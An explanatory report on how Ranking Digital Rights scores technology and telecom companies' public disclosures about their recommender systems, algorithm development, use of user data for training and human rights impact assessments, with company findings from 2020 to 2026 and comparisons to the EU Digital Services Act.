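# Ranking Digital Rights on what technology companies disclose about their algorithms and recommender systems

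## How does Ranking Digital Rights score what companies say about their algorithms?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a non-profit research initiative that grades large technology and telecommunications companies on the policies they publish about freedom of expression and privacy. Rebecca MacKinnon, a writer on internet freedom, founded it in 2013, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Its first index, published in 2015, ranked 16 companies. RDR worked from New America, a think tank in Washington, until 1 January 2024, when, according to Ranking Digital Rights, it moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social and environmental record. RDR left the Alliance in 2026, and on 20 April its staff announced in *RDR embraces autonomy and community power* that it would continue as an independent initiative. Superbloom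 Design became its fiscal sponsor, which means it receives and administers money for RDR.

RDR's latest ranking of the big platforms covers 14 companies and 43 of their services, from messaging apps to assistants such as Alexa and Siri (Ranking Digital Rights, *Executive Summary*, 2025). Its researchers read what each company has made public and do not test the products. The score measures how much information the company discloses where an ordinary user could find and understand it.

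A recommender system is software that selects and orders much of what people see on a platform, such as the posts in a feed, the results of a search or the next video. A typical one uses variables such as whom a person follows and what they watched before to estimate how likely they are to respond to each item, then puts the most likely at the top. RDR treats recommender systems as one kind of algorithmic system, its term for any system that uses algorithms, machine learning or related technology to automate, optimise or personalise decisions. In *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems*, RDR raises concerns that a system tuned for engagement can favour controversial and inflammatory material, and that outsiders can manipulate it to spread disinformation.

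By 2020 many companies had answered such concerns with their own principles for "ethical" or "responsible" AI. RDR instead judges companies by human rights standards. Brouillette, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *RDR Corporate Accountability Index*, pointed to a growing consensus among advocates and experts that these standards apply more universally and make companies easier to hold to account. Google promised not to build technologies whose purpose goes against international law and human rights, and Microsoft promised to take human rights "into account". Brouillette and colleagues found that both fell short because neither company made human rights the governing framework for its AI work. Telefónica and Vodafone did better because they committed outright to respecting human rights.

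Using human rights as the standard also has a practical advantage, because a company can rewrite its own ethics principles but not the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. However, the Declaration dates from 1948 and offers no guidance on news feeds. RDR also drew on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect those rights, and on a 2020 Council of Europe recommendation on algorithmic systems. It still had to turn these documents into questions that a researcher could answer from a company's help page.

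### Consultation and pilot

That work began in January 2019. RDR first published "risk scenarios", which described how targeted advertising and algorithms might harm people's rights and proposed practices to reduce the harm. Its staff used those practices to draft indicators, the scored standards that make up the index. More than 90 experts commented, and RDR published the drafts in October 2019.

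Brouillette and colleagues then tested 25 draft indicators on eight companies and reported the results in March 2020. Five were US platforms, namely Google, Apple, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook. The other three, Vodafone, Telefónica and Deutsche Telekom, were European telecoms. RDR included the telecoms because its earlier research had found European telecoms among the few companies that assessed the risks of their algorithms. It did not apply every indicator to every company, and it gave no scores because the standards were still provisional.

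Most of the platforms acknowledged that they used algorithms to rank content, but they did not clearly explain how the systems worked or give users clear options to control them. Disclosure varied considerably between companies. Facebook gave fairly detailed information about the factors behind its News Feed, explained how to favour posts from people or from organisations, and told users that they could not opt in to algorithmic ranking, which meant that it was on by default. Google named several variables for Search but offered no way to control them. For YouTube, it offered controls but named no variables and did not refer to algorithms. The researchers found nothing on the subject from Apple for iOS.

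Under RDR's standards, to "clearly disclose" something, a company must explain it in public materials that users can easily find and understand. Twitter had described its ranking technology in detail on its engineering blog, but Brouillette and colleagues thought an average user would struggle to find or understand the post. Twitter's help page for users explained how to adjust the timeline but did not mention that an algorithm arranged it. The researchers therefore concluded that Twitter had not clearly disclosed its use of algorithms.

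RDR revised the wording after the pilot, for instance by dropping one question on whether companies define a "bot" (an automated account) and another on guidelines for checking the advertising audiences that algorithms generate. It sent out a full draft for a last round of comment in April 2020 and issued the final standards that June (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020).

### The questions

Each indicator consists of elements, which are questions that researchers answer one at a time. The letter in an indicator's name gives its category: G for governance, F for freedom of expression and information, P for privacy. RDR groups the indicators that concern algorithmic systems into what it calls the algorithmic transparency lens.

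| Indicator | What RDR looks for | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| G1, element 3 | An explicit commitment to human rights in developing and using algorithmic systems | 1 |
| G4d | Assessment of how algorithmic systems affect human rights | 8 |
| F1d | An accessible policy on how the company uses algorithmic systems | 3 |
| F2d | Direct notice to users when that policy changes | 4 |
| F3a, element 4 | An explanation of how algorithms flag content that may break the rules | 1 |
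| F3c, element 4 | Human review of advertising audiences that algorithms generate | 1 |
| F12 | An explanation of how the company curates, recommends and ranks content | 5 |
| F13 | Rules for bots, and evidence that the company enforces them | 4 |
| P1b | An accessible policy on how the company develops algorithmic systems | 3 |
| P2b | Direct notice to users when the development policy changes | 4 |
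| P7, elements 7 and 8 | Users' control over the use of their information to develop algorithmic systems, and the default setting | 2 |

G4d covers human rights impact assessments, in which a company studies how a product or policy may harm users' rights so that it can reduce the harm. RDR asks whether the company assesses risks to freedom of expression and information, risks to privacy, and risks of discrimination. The remaining elements cover whether the company investigates further when an assessment raises a concern, whether senior executives or the board consider the results, and whether the company repeats the assessments on a regular schedule. RDR also checks whether an outside party vouches for the assessments and whether that party holds a reputable accreditation. It expects companies to disclose that they conduct these assessments and what the process covers, but not to publish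 detailed results, which may be sensitive.

Under F1d, RDR wants a policy that describes how the company deploys algorithms across its services, much as terms of service describe what users may post. Under P1b, it wants a policy on how the company builds, trains and tests those systems. RDR files P1b under privacy because this work often uses information about the company's users. Both policies must be easy to find, easy to understand and available in the main languages of the company's home market. F2d and P2b cover whether the company promises to notify users directly of changes to these policies, how and how far in advance it will do so, and whether it keeps a public archive or change log. These four indicators contain 14 of the lens's 36 elements, so a company without the two policies can lose a lot of credit. In the pilot, none of the eight companies had a clear policy of either kind.

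In the two elements of P7, RDR asks whether people can control how the company uses their information to develop algorithmic systems, and whether the company says if it uses that information by default.

F12 is the indicator for recommender systems proper. Its five elements ask whether the company clearly discloses:

1. whether it uses algorithmic systems to curate, recommend or rank content;
2. how it deploys them, including the variables that influence them;
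3. what options users have to control those variables;
4. whether the systems operate automatically by default;
5. that users can opt in to them.

Unlike the other elements, element 5 depends on what a company offers users as well as what it discloses. A company can satisfy element 4 by disclosing that its ranking is on by default, but it earns credit on element 5 only if it offers an opt-in and says so. Brouillette and colleagues called opt-in "the preferred default option". F12 therefore reflects a view of how recommender systems ought to work, as well as a demand that companies explain the ones they have. A company that is open about its system but disagrees with RDR about defaults cannot get full marks.

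### From answers to percentages

RDR's *Methods & Standards* sets out the scoring rule. A company earns 100 points for full disclosure on an element and 50 for partial disclosure, however much or little is missing. It earns nothing if the researchers find no disclosure, or if what it has published on the subject doesn't answer the question. Elements that do not apply to a service are left out of the average.

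An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a video service says plainly that an algorithm picks its recommendations, which is full credit on element 1 of F12. It names a few of the variables and describes a few of the controls, for partial credit on elements 2 and 3. About defaults and opting in it says nothing. Its score on F12 is

(100 + 50 + 50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 40%.

If element 5 had not applied to this service, RDR would have divided the same 200 points by four, giving a score of 50%.

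RDR evaluates policies at several levels, including those of the parent company and of each service. The scorecards in Ranking Digital Rights' *Telecommunications companies* (2026) describe a company's score as the average across the services RDR evaluated, with equal weight for each. If the owner of the invented video service also ran a search engine that scored 80% on F12, the company's F12 score under that rule would be 60%. A service with a billion users counts as much as a minor one from the same company.

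The lens score is also an average. RDR introduced the lens in 2022 in an earlier version of its *Data Explorer*, and Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025) lists the same indicators and elements. If each row of the table above counts once, which is the natural reading of RDR's description, the single question from G1 counts as much as all eight in G4d. F12 then makes up one eleventh of the lens, and the invented company's 60% would add about five and a half points to its total. A lens score therefore mostly measures governance and general policies on algorithms, so a company could explain its feed rather well and still score low.

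A company's overall index score is the average of its results on all the indicators. The 2020 index increased these from 35 to 58, so totals from before 2020 are not directly comparable with later ones. The new indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising lowered most companies' scores considerably. *Data Explorer* figures show that between the 2019 and 2020 editions, Alphabet (Google's parent company) fell from 61% to 48% and Microsoft from 62% to 50%. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* (2020) attributes the general decline to the new standards, and notes that most companies' overall scores fell even though some had improved their policies. Twitter lost only two points, helped by what it disclosed on the new freedom of expression indicators.

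### Who does the reading, and when it stops

The research has seven steps. A first team collects each company's policies and proposes an answer for every element, and a second team checks its work. RDR's own staff settle the disagreements. They then review the indicators across all the companies to make sure that every company faces the same standard, a step they call horizontal review. Companies first see their preliminary results in the fifth step, when they can comment on them. RDR then does a second horizontal review and calculates the final scores. For the 2020 index, RDR used 32 outside researchers from 17 countries, who read the policies in the language of the company's operating market.

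Companies can contest their scores, often in calls or meetings with RDR, but RDR considers a change only when the company points to a public document that supports it. A company gets no credit for an internal process it has never described publicly, even if the process is excellent.

When a company's policies differ by location, RDR evaluates the ones for its home market. For example, it grades Meta on the privacy policy for users in the United States and doesn't count anything Meta promises only to Europeans.

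Each edition also has a policy cut-off date, which RDR announces to the companies well in advance, and RDR ignores anything published after it. The 2020 index covered policies active between 9 February 2019 and 15 September 2020. The cut-off for the 2025 edition was in August 2024, so a transparency report that X, formerly Twitter, published that September came too late to count, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025). RDR used the same indicators and method in 2025 as in 2022, apart from re-assessing a small number of elements, which makes those two editions much easier to compare than 2019 and 2020. But the 2025 scores describe policies from the summer of 2024, and some of these companies rewrite their policies often.

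## What do platforms tell users about ranking and recommendation, and what can users control?

In the 2020 index, the first to score companies on their recommender systems, nine of the 14 platforms gave some information about whether they used algorithms to curate, recommend or rank content. All nine were vague about how they used them. Biddle and Zhang wrote in *Moving fast and breaking us all* that no platform had come close to giving an adequate explanation.

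Google Search, Microsoft's Bing and Russia's Yandex each published a high-level account of their main ranking factors, including page relevance, content quality, search context and user settings. Users can't learn from such a list when a company changes its system. In April 2020, people in Russia who searched Yandex for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny suddenly saw overwhelmingly negative results. After public pressure, Yandex explained that its engineers had tested an experimental feature and later removed it.

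Facebook and Twitter described how they chose what to show in their main feeds, and named factors such as how recent a post was, whether it had photos or video, and how users had interacted with it. Biddle and Zhang found this information fragmented and hard to locate. Facebook also used algorithms in many other features, including group recommendations. In a 2016 study focused on Germany, Facebook researchers found that 64% of people who joined an extremist group did so because the platform recommended it. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Congress in October 2020 that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, but The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, later found that it was still doing so. RDR's scores cannot reveal this kind of discrepancy between what a company says and what it does.

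The most conspicuous gap was at YouTube. Google had often mentioned its recommendation algorithms in public, but it had no operational policy explaining how YouTube used them. Some of its US competitors had published more, and outside researchers had already raised concerns about YouTube's tendency to recommend extreme videos.

### Better explanations, few development policies

Two years later, *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard* (Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues, 2022) reported that most companies that disclosed something about curation still did not explain what controls users had. Meta, for example, gave some information about ranking on Facebook and less about Instagram. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Meta Platforms, Inc*, the company did not explain how Instagram users could control the variables used in ranking or whether algorithmic ranking was on by default.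 Amazon acknowledged that its store recommended products based on users' interests and activity on the site, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Amazon.com, Inc* noted that the company did not explain how the system worked.

The explanations had improved by the 2025 edition. In *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out*, Ndiwalana compared ten social media services, including Facebook, YouTube, LinkedIn, X and Russia's VKontakte, and judged TikTok's disclosure the most transparent. TikTok comprehensively explained how its recommendations work and which parameters they use. Meta disclosed more than before about how it curates, recommends and ranks content on Facebook and Instagram, and made some of its policies on the use of algorithms easier to find.

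Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2025) credits Google with a policy that explains how YouTube's recommendations work and what variables affect them. RDR also found a policy for Google Search, but nothing similar for Gmail, Google Drive, Android or Google Assistant. Apple likewise explained the algorithms behind the App Store but not those in its other services. Ranking Digital Rights' *Apple, Inc* recommended that the company clarify whether it ranks or recommends content to users at all.

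Alibaba made a bigger change, from publishing no rules on its use of algorithms in 2020 to describing the main algorithms on its shopping site Taobao and its voice assistant AliGenie by 2025. RDR called it the first Chinese company to give a detailed account of how its primary algorithms function, although it still gave little detail about its recommender system.

A 2022 Chinese regulation requires companies whose recommender systems have strong potential to influence public opinion to file basic information about their algorithms with the government. In its 2025 scorecard, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited*, Ranking Digital Rights wrote that Alibaba "went beyond compliance" by also sharing the core principles with users. That seems too generous, because Article 16 of the regulation requires providers to tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and to publish its basic principles,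 purposes and main mechanisms. Alibaba may still have published more than the law required.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, also disclosed some details of its recommender systems in 2025, according to Global Voices' *Global digital rights report reveals unexpected boost in transparency* (2025), but it did not reveal how it used people's information to develop algorithms.

Few companies explained how they build and train these systems, which indicator P1b covers. In 2022 only Microsoft earned any credit for a development policy, and only because of LinkedIn, which RDR was evaluating for the first time. LinkedIn explained in vague terms how it used members' data to develop machine learning models and how it dealt with bias in large AI applications. LinkedIn connects employers with job seekers, so how it orders content can affect people's livelihoods. Google disclosed its first development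 policy by the 2025 edition, while Apple, Alibaba and TikTok still had none.

Ndiwalana praised TikTok's transparency on "algorithmic development" because it clearly described how its recommendations work. That description covers a system in use, not how TikTok develops its algorithms. Ranking Digital Rights' *ByteDance Ltd*, the scorecard for TikTok's parent company, states that TikTok disclosed no policy for developing its algorithms.

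### Turning recommendations off

Under F12, RDR checks whether users can change what goes into a personalised feed and whether they can switch it off. In the 2025 edition, it found that TikTok explained its recommender system but gave users no way to opt out of it.

The clearest progress on opting out came from China. Abrougui and colleagues reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had all let users opt out of recommendations on their major services to comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Law. The law took effect on 1 November 2021, the policy cut-off date for RDR's 2022 edition. Under Article 24, companies that use automated decisions to push information or marketing to people must offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.

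The law's effect is less clear in Alibaba's case, because Taobao's privacy policy already offered an opt-out more than a year before the law came into force. Ranking Digital Rights noted in its 2020 scorecard, which counted policies published up to September 2020, that the policy let users opt out of content curation and recommendation. In its 2022 scorecard, it wrote that Taobao "began allowing" users to opt out in accordance with the law. The earlier offer was vague, so the law may have led Taobao to make it clearer or easier to use.

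The opt-outs did not resolve RDR's other concerns. In 2022, RDR rated Alibaba above most companies for openness about curation, but still found it unclear how the company's systems worked and what options users had to control them. Ranking Digital Rights' *Tencent Holdings Limited* describes Tencent's information on algorithms as incomplete and recommends that the company give users more options. An opt-out lets users leave a personalised feed, but it doesn't let them keep the feed and reduce the influence of, say, what they watched last week. It also falls short of the opt-in that RDR prefers.

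### Keeping data out of training

Turning off personalised recommendations does not necessarily stop a company from using records of what people watch, say or buy to develop its algorithms. Taobao, for example, lets users opt out of recommendations and, according to RDR's 2025 scorecard, also uses information about them, with identifying details removed, to develop algorithms.

In 2020, only Alibaba, Apple and Baidu told users that they used user information to develop or train algorithmic systems. Of the three, only Alibaba clearly disclosed that it did so by default, with de-identified data. Apple promised users a "means to consent and control such data use", but Biddle and Zhang found no direct evidence of when or how users could exercise that control.

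By 2025, RDR's main complaint about algorithms had become that companies fed the data of billions of people into their AI models "with no way for users to opt out", as it wrote in the press release for that year's Index, *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Ndiwalana's article makes the same claim in its title and cites the backlash Meta faced in 2024 over a privacy policy that let it train AI on years of user data without consent.

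The headline is not literally true, because Ndiwalana also reports that Amazon and Apple let users control how the companies use their data to train the algorithms behind Alexa and Siri. The finding for most other companies was that they did not disclose whether users had any such control. A company with a setting that it never clearly explains would therefore get the same result as a company with no setting. A more accurate headline would have been that most companies don't tell users whether they can opt out.

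RDR had firmer evidence in two cases. AliGenie denied users the option. TikTok acknowledged that it used its users' information to improve its "machine learning models and algorithms", and RDR found that they could not control this. TikTok was also the only one of the ten social media services to disclose clearly that it used people's data in this way by default.

### The four voice assistants

The assistants that offered control over training data came last on algorithmic transparency under RDR's standards.

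| Assistant | Place among the four on algorithmic transparency, 2025 | Can users control the use of their data in training? |
|---|---|---|
| AliGenie (Alibaba) | Highest | No |
| Google Assistant | Between AliGenie and the other two | Not disclosed |
| Alexa (Amazon) | Tied for lowest | Yes |
| Siri (Apple) | Tied for lowest | Yes |

Control over training data is one of many questions in RDR's algorithmic transparency lens, and AliGenie gained points on others by describing its main algorithms. RDR also gives credit for disclosing an unwelcome default, so a company can earn points for telling users it trains on their data even if it gives them no choice. For someone who wants an assistant that keeps their recordings out of training, the last column is more useful than the ranking.

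AliGenie's lead partly dates back to 2022, when only AliGenie disclosed anything about using people's interests, hobbies and browsing habits to recommend content and products. Siri and Google Assistant were well ahead of Alexa and AliGenie on RDR's standards as a whole that year. Alexa had just added information about its use of personal data in training.

Abrougui and colleagues pointed out that a search engine shows several results, which makes it obvious that a question may have more than one answer. A voice assistant usually reads out only one, and users tend to take it as fact, so ranking matters more on an assistant in this respect. Most assistants also have to listen constantly for their wake word, so they sometimes record things they shouldn't. Google Assistant is built into more than a billion devices, but Google disclosed nothing about how its users could control the use of their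 data to develop algorithms.

The "Yes" for Alexa also needs some caution, because a documented control may not work. The US Federal Trade Commission penalised Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them, though that case concerned deletion rather than training.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) overlaps with much of F12, but compliance is mandatory. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must explain which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, why some count for more than others, and any options users have to change the parameters. If there are several ways to order the content, users must be able to switch between them from the part of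 the service where the content appears.

Article 27 doesn't oblige a platform to have such options, but Article 38 requires them from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the law calls very large online platforms and search engines. For each recommender system, these services must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. A feed in date order would qualify, and a list of what is popular in a country could too. The first group of these services had to comply from late August 2023, almost a year before RDR's cut-off for the 2025 edition.

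The DSA is less strict than RDR about defaults. Under the DSA, a platform can profile everyone from the start as long as it offers an option without profiling, whereas RDR wants users to opt in. Neither article gives people a way to keep their data out of training.

None of the 14 companies in the 2025 edition has its home market in the EU, so Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) probably gives no credit for a feature that a company offers only there. It can give credit for an explanation that a company writes because of the EU's Digital Services Act but publishes for users everywhere. RDR recorded no opt-out at all for TikTok, even though the Act requires TikTok, as a very large platform, to offer users in the EU a feed without profiling. The most likely reason is that RDR was reading the policies for users elsewhere, so its finding is not a reliable description of what TikTok users in France or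 Poland can do.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including how their algorithms contribute to those risks. (Ndiwalana attributes this duty to the EU AI Act, but it comes from the DSA, as RDR's own scorecards indicate.) The first reports on these assessments became public in November 2024. RDR explained in its scorecards for TikTok, Google and Apple that it had not considered the reports because they appeared after the cut-off date. It did not exclude them for being European, so company-wide reports like these might count in a future edition.

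### Changes since August 2024

Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, found that most very large platforms had publicly released their 2025 DSA reports by mid-December that year. Google's report, dated 28 August, gives results for individual services, including Search (Google, 2025). In a separate report on its response to its DSA audit, Google wrote that its ranking and recommendation systems deliver reliable information and that it provides tools to give users "added context and control".

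Documents like these may contain much that the 2025 scores don't reflect, but they are not written for ordinary users. RDR could object to a long report to regulators on the same grounds as it did to Twitter's engineering blog post in its pilot. A platform would do better to put the same facts on a help page.

Other companies have changed their policies in ways that affect users more directly. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* traced differences between LinkedIn's terms in different jurisdictions. Microsoft had earned credit in 2022 for LinkedIn's explanation of how it used members' data. In February 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped commitments in its AI principles against developing AI for weapons and surveillance. That change did not concern recommendations, but the principles are among the documents RDR consults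 when it scores a company's algorithms.

After the 2025 edition came out, the digital rights group Access Now took RDR's recommendations to the companies. It asked TikTok to let users decide whether it can use their data to develop its algorithms, including to train models.

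## Do companies assess how their algorithms affect human rights?

A company can clearly explain how its feed works without checking whether the feed harms anyone. RDR scores companies separately on whether they promise to respect human rights when building and using algorithms (element 3 of indicator G1) and whether they show evidence of studying the algorithms' effects (G4d). Several companies have scored well on one and badly on the other.

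Ranking Digital Rights' *G4(d). Impact assessment* explains why G4d covers privacy, expression and discrimination. Companies may develop algorithms using people's information without their informed consent, which violates their privacy. Algorithms can also interfere with what people can say or find out. Because personalisation relies on what a company knows or guesses about someone, it can lead to discrimination, for instance if a housing advert never reaches people of one ethnicity.

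RDR expects companies to make these checks part of their formal, regular procedures, so one study after a scandal is not enough for full marks. Three of the indicator's eight elements cover the three risks. A company that fully disclosed that it assessed all three, but disclosed nothing about follow-up, senior oversight, timing or outside assurance, would score three out of eight, or 37.5%.

### Promises

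By the time of the 2020 index, four of the 14 platforms had published AI principles or an ethics commitment, and six belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that large technology companies helped to found. Biddle and Zhang found that none of the 14 had committed to respecting human rights when developing and using algorithms, although the telecoms Telefónica and Vodafone had.

Google's AI principles show why general principles fell short. Google had ruled out technologies whose purpose goes against human rights, but the purpose of YouTube's recommender system is to find videos that people will watch, which violates nobody's rights. If the system promotes incitement, the harm is a side effect, which a promise about purposes does not cover. Google also ruled out AI that was likely to "cause overall harm", but the word "overall" lets it decide that benefits to most users outweigh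 harm to a few, a trade-off that human rights exist partly to prevent. Microsoft's promise to take human rights "into account" is weak because a company can take something into account and then decide against it.

Telefónica wrote in its AI principles that it was "strongly committed to respecting Human Rights", and Vodafone made protecting them a main pillar of the AI framework it published in June 2019. Deutsche Telekom had guidelines for responsible AI and a blog post on "digital ethics". Brouillette and colleagues did not count these as a human rights commitment, because the company did not name human rights as a guiding principle in either.

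Meta came closer to a commitment in the 2022 edition. In a new human rights policy, it pledged to let human rights guide its work on AI and recognised the importance of the OECD's AI principles. RDR gave it partial credit for an implied commitment. Meta objected that the policy "clearly specifies" how human rights guide its AI research and development. In *Meta Can Do Better, If They Try* (2022), RDR replied that this still fell short of committing, and asked Meta to make the promise explicit. This small difference in wording matters when rights conflict with growth. A company "guided" by human rights can knowingly violate them and say that it weighed them, whereas one that had promised to respect them would have broken its word.

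In 2025, only Samsung had an explicit and clearly worded commitment to human rights in developing its algorithms. Ndiwalana described Alibaba's and Alphabet's commitments as limited in scope and often unclear. Amazon and Apple had ethical AI principles but no such commitment.

Samsung has shown little sign of acting on its promise. Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms* (2025) urges the company to extend its human rights checks to its algorithms, publish policies on how it builds and uses them, and provide core information about its recommender systems. The recommendations Access Now sent to companies mentioned only one existing check at Samsung, a review of data privacy risks.

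### Early assessments at Microsoft and Facebook

Microsoft was the only US platform in RDR's pilot to disclose that it assessed the effects of its algorithms. Telefónica disclosed much more, reporting that it assessed all three kinds of risk and investigated further when it found a problem. Deutsche Telekom disclosed only that it assessed risks to privacy.

Microsoft stated in its human rights report for 2019 that it had begun a "major forward looking" assessment of its AI work at the start of its 2017 financial year. Biddle and Zhang found no further detail, such as which products the assessment covered or whether it had changed anything. Brouillette and colleagues did find two stated goals, which were to identify the human rights risks of AI and to present responsible AI as serving human rights. The second is an odd goal for a study that is supposed to look for harm.

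The 2020 index also credited Apple, Facebook and Verizon Media, which then owned Yahoo Mail, with assessing whether their algorithms might discriminate or violate people's privacy, as Microsoft had done. Most of the four did not describe what the assessments involved or which groups of people they considered.

Facebook had also commissioned an outside civil rights audit, whose final report came out in July 2020. The audit grew out of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which showed that advertisers on Facebook could target or exclude chosen "ethnic affinity groups". Civil rights groups then sued Facebook for enabling violations of the Fair Housing Act, a US law that bans discrimination against people looking for a home.

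According to Biddle and Zhang, the auditors called Facebook's efforts to reduce discrimination by its recommendation and advertising systems "nascent" and wrote that they had not received full access to the details. The audit covered only the United States, and Facebook appeared to have adjusted its systems only to comply with US anti-discrimination law, although it used them worldwide. Abrougui and colleagues wrote that the audit's review of ad targeting covered only discrimination, so it left out two of the three risks in RDR's standard.

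By 2025, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) considered some of Meta's disclosures in the audit outdated. In a 2023 blog post, Meta had described a framework for assessing effects on civil rights, but RDR found little further information about it.

### Process or results?

Meta also complained in 2022 that RDR gave companies no credit for publishing what their assessments found. RDR conceded that its indicators focus on procedure. It acknowledged that Meta had worked with outside consultancies to publish short assessments of its effects in several countries, but said the company had been less open about its algorithms and targeted advertising. RDR added that human rights groups had criticised how little Meta revealed from its assessment of hate speech and incitement on its platforms in India.

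Meta has a point, because a company could get full marks on G4d without disclosing any harm it had found. RDR doesn't require detailed results because they may be sensitive, which is a fair reason. However, this makes a high score good evidence that a company describes its process well, but much weaker evidence that the process protects anyone. Meta's country studies don't solve this problem, since a brief summary about one country reveals little about how a ranking system affects people elsewhere.

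### What changed by 2025

In each of its 2020, 2022 and 2025 editions, RDR found that fewer than half of the 14 platforms, or six at most, assessed how their algorithms affect human rights.

Companies have been more willing to examine government policies than their own operations. In 2022, Microsoft earned the only perfect score on any of RDR's indicators for human rights assessments, for studying how government policies affect expression and privacy. It disclosed much less about assessing its own operations. By 2025, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all regularly assessed the effects of government regulations, but RDR still wanted Tencent to extend its assessment of algorithms beyond its existing work on AI. This pattern is unsurprising, since a company that studies its recommender system may find fault with the product that earns its money, while any fault it finds in a law is the government's.

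Ndiwalana reported small changes at four companies. Meta had become somewhat more open since 2020 about assessing the risks its algorithms pose to freedom of expression. Alphabet and Tencent had improved slightly since 2022 on assessing discrimination. Microsoft had got worse, and RDR found no disclosure from it on discrimination.

Ndiwalana also credited Alphabet with stating for the first time, in its 2022 AI principles, that it would incorporate its privacy principles into its AI, but Google's original 2018 principles already contained that promise. The promise also concerns design, and a company still has to check whether the design protects privacy.

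Despite the finding on Microsoft, the company says it checks its AI for harm. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a public account of how it manages AI risks, describes an internal Responsible AI Impact Assessment. Microsoft classes uses as "sensitive" if they could significantly affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Teams must report these uses to its Office of Responsible AI and go through extra steps.

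According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, well after RDR's cut-off in August 2024. The reviews suggest a much more developed process than the one Microsoft mentioned in 2019, but the totals do not show whether anyone has examined LinkedIn's feed for discrimination.

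When Access Now raised RDR's findings with Microsoft, the company replied that a third party was reviewing which human rights were most at risk from its supply chain, operations and products. Microsoft promised to publish a summary of the review.

### Assessments under the Digital Services Act

European law now requires many of these companies to do something close to what RDR asks. Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must carry out their systemic risk assessments at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms. (The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

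The DSA covers more kinds of harm than G4d. Its list includes privacy, expression and non-discrimination, along with the spread of illegal content and effects on elections, public health and children. It also requires yearly independent audits and the publication of results, although companies may remove confidential information. But RDR's standard applies to companies of any size and to their users everywhere, whereas a platform can comply with the DSA by studying only its effects in the EU.

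The first DSA reports came out too late for RDR to count them in 2025. Eight of the 14 companies own at least one service that the European Commission put on its first list of very large platforms and search engines in April 2023: Alibaba (through its shopping site AliExpress), Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and X. The duty to assess those services had applied to all eight for almost a year by RDR's cut-off. RDR found public evidence of assessments at fewer than half of the companies, even though more than half were already legally required to carry them out, at least for Europe.

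The reports may not satisfy RDR when it does consider them. *From First to Second Iteration*, a study by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, compared how platforms dealt with risks to public debate and elections in their first set of reports and their second, published in November 2025, and found no substantive progress. Platforms still blamed these risks mainly on "bad actors", which draws attention to people who abuse a recommender system and away from how the company designed it.

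### The telecoms in 2026

Newer data for the comparison with telecoms comes from Ranking Digital Rights (2026), which in June launched its first assessment of 12 large telecoms since 2022. The assessment covers policies in force on 31 August 2025. The table combines the commitments Ucciferri reports in *Signal vs. noise* with the 2022 and 2026 scores from Ranking Digital Rights' *G4d. Impact assessment*.

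| Company | Commitment on algorithms, 2026 | G4d score, 2022 | G4d score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telefónica | Human rights | 100% | 88% |
| AT&T | Ethics or general principles | 63% | 50% |
| América Móvil | Human rights | 0% | 19% |
| e& (formerly Etisalat) | Ethics or general principles | 0% | 19% |
| Deutsche Telekom | Human rights | 19% | 13% |
| Axiata | Ethics or general principles | 0% | 8% |
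| MTN | Human rights | 0% | 0% |
| Telenor | Human rights | 0% | 0% |
| Vodafone | Human rights | 0% | 0% |
| Orange | Ethics or general principles | 0% | 0% |
| Airtel | None | 0% | 0% |
| Ooredoo | None | 0% | 0% |

The telecoms still make commitments far more often than the platforms. Six of the 12 telecoms explicitly commit to respecting human rights when they develop and use algorithms, compared with one of the 14 platforms a year earlier. This commitment may be easier for telecoms to make because their business depends less on ranking content.

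Their lead is much smaller on assessments. Six telecoms now get some credit on G4d, up from three in 2022, but the average score rose only from about 15% to 16% because the scores of all three earlier companies fell. Some of the new disclosures are also thin. América Móvil's privacy policy now commits it to data protection assessments when it processes data using AI, and e& stated that its AI development must follow current privacy rules. Ucciferri called these examples "isolated and non-committal".

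The scores also show that a company's commitment to human rights is a poor guide to whether it assesses its algorithms. AT&T has not committed to human rights in its use of algorithms, yet it came second on G4d. It received partial credit for assessing each of the three risks and for doing so on a schedule, and full credit for investigating problems further and for involving senior leaders. Vodafone has had a human rights commitment in its AI framework since 2019 but scored zero on G4d in both editions.

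## Which companies score lowest, have scores risen, and what do the scores show?

RDR first counted its standards on algorithms and targeted advertising in the 2020 index, and including them lowered companies' overall scores by about five points on average. Google lost more than 13 points and Facebook more than 11, according to RDR's *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021). RDR attributed the five-point drop to the algorithm standards in that newsletter, but to the algorithm and advertising standards together in the index's executive summary, so the effect of the algorithm standards alone is unclear.

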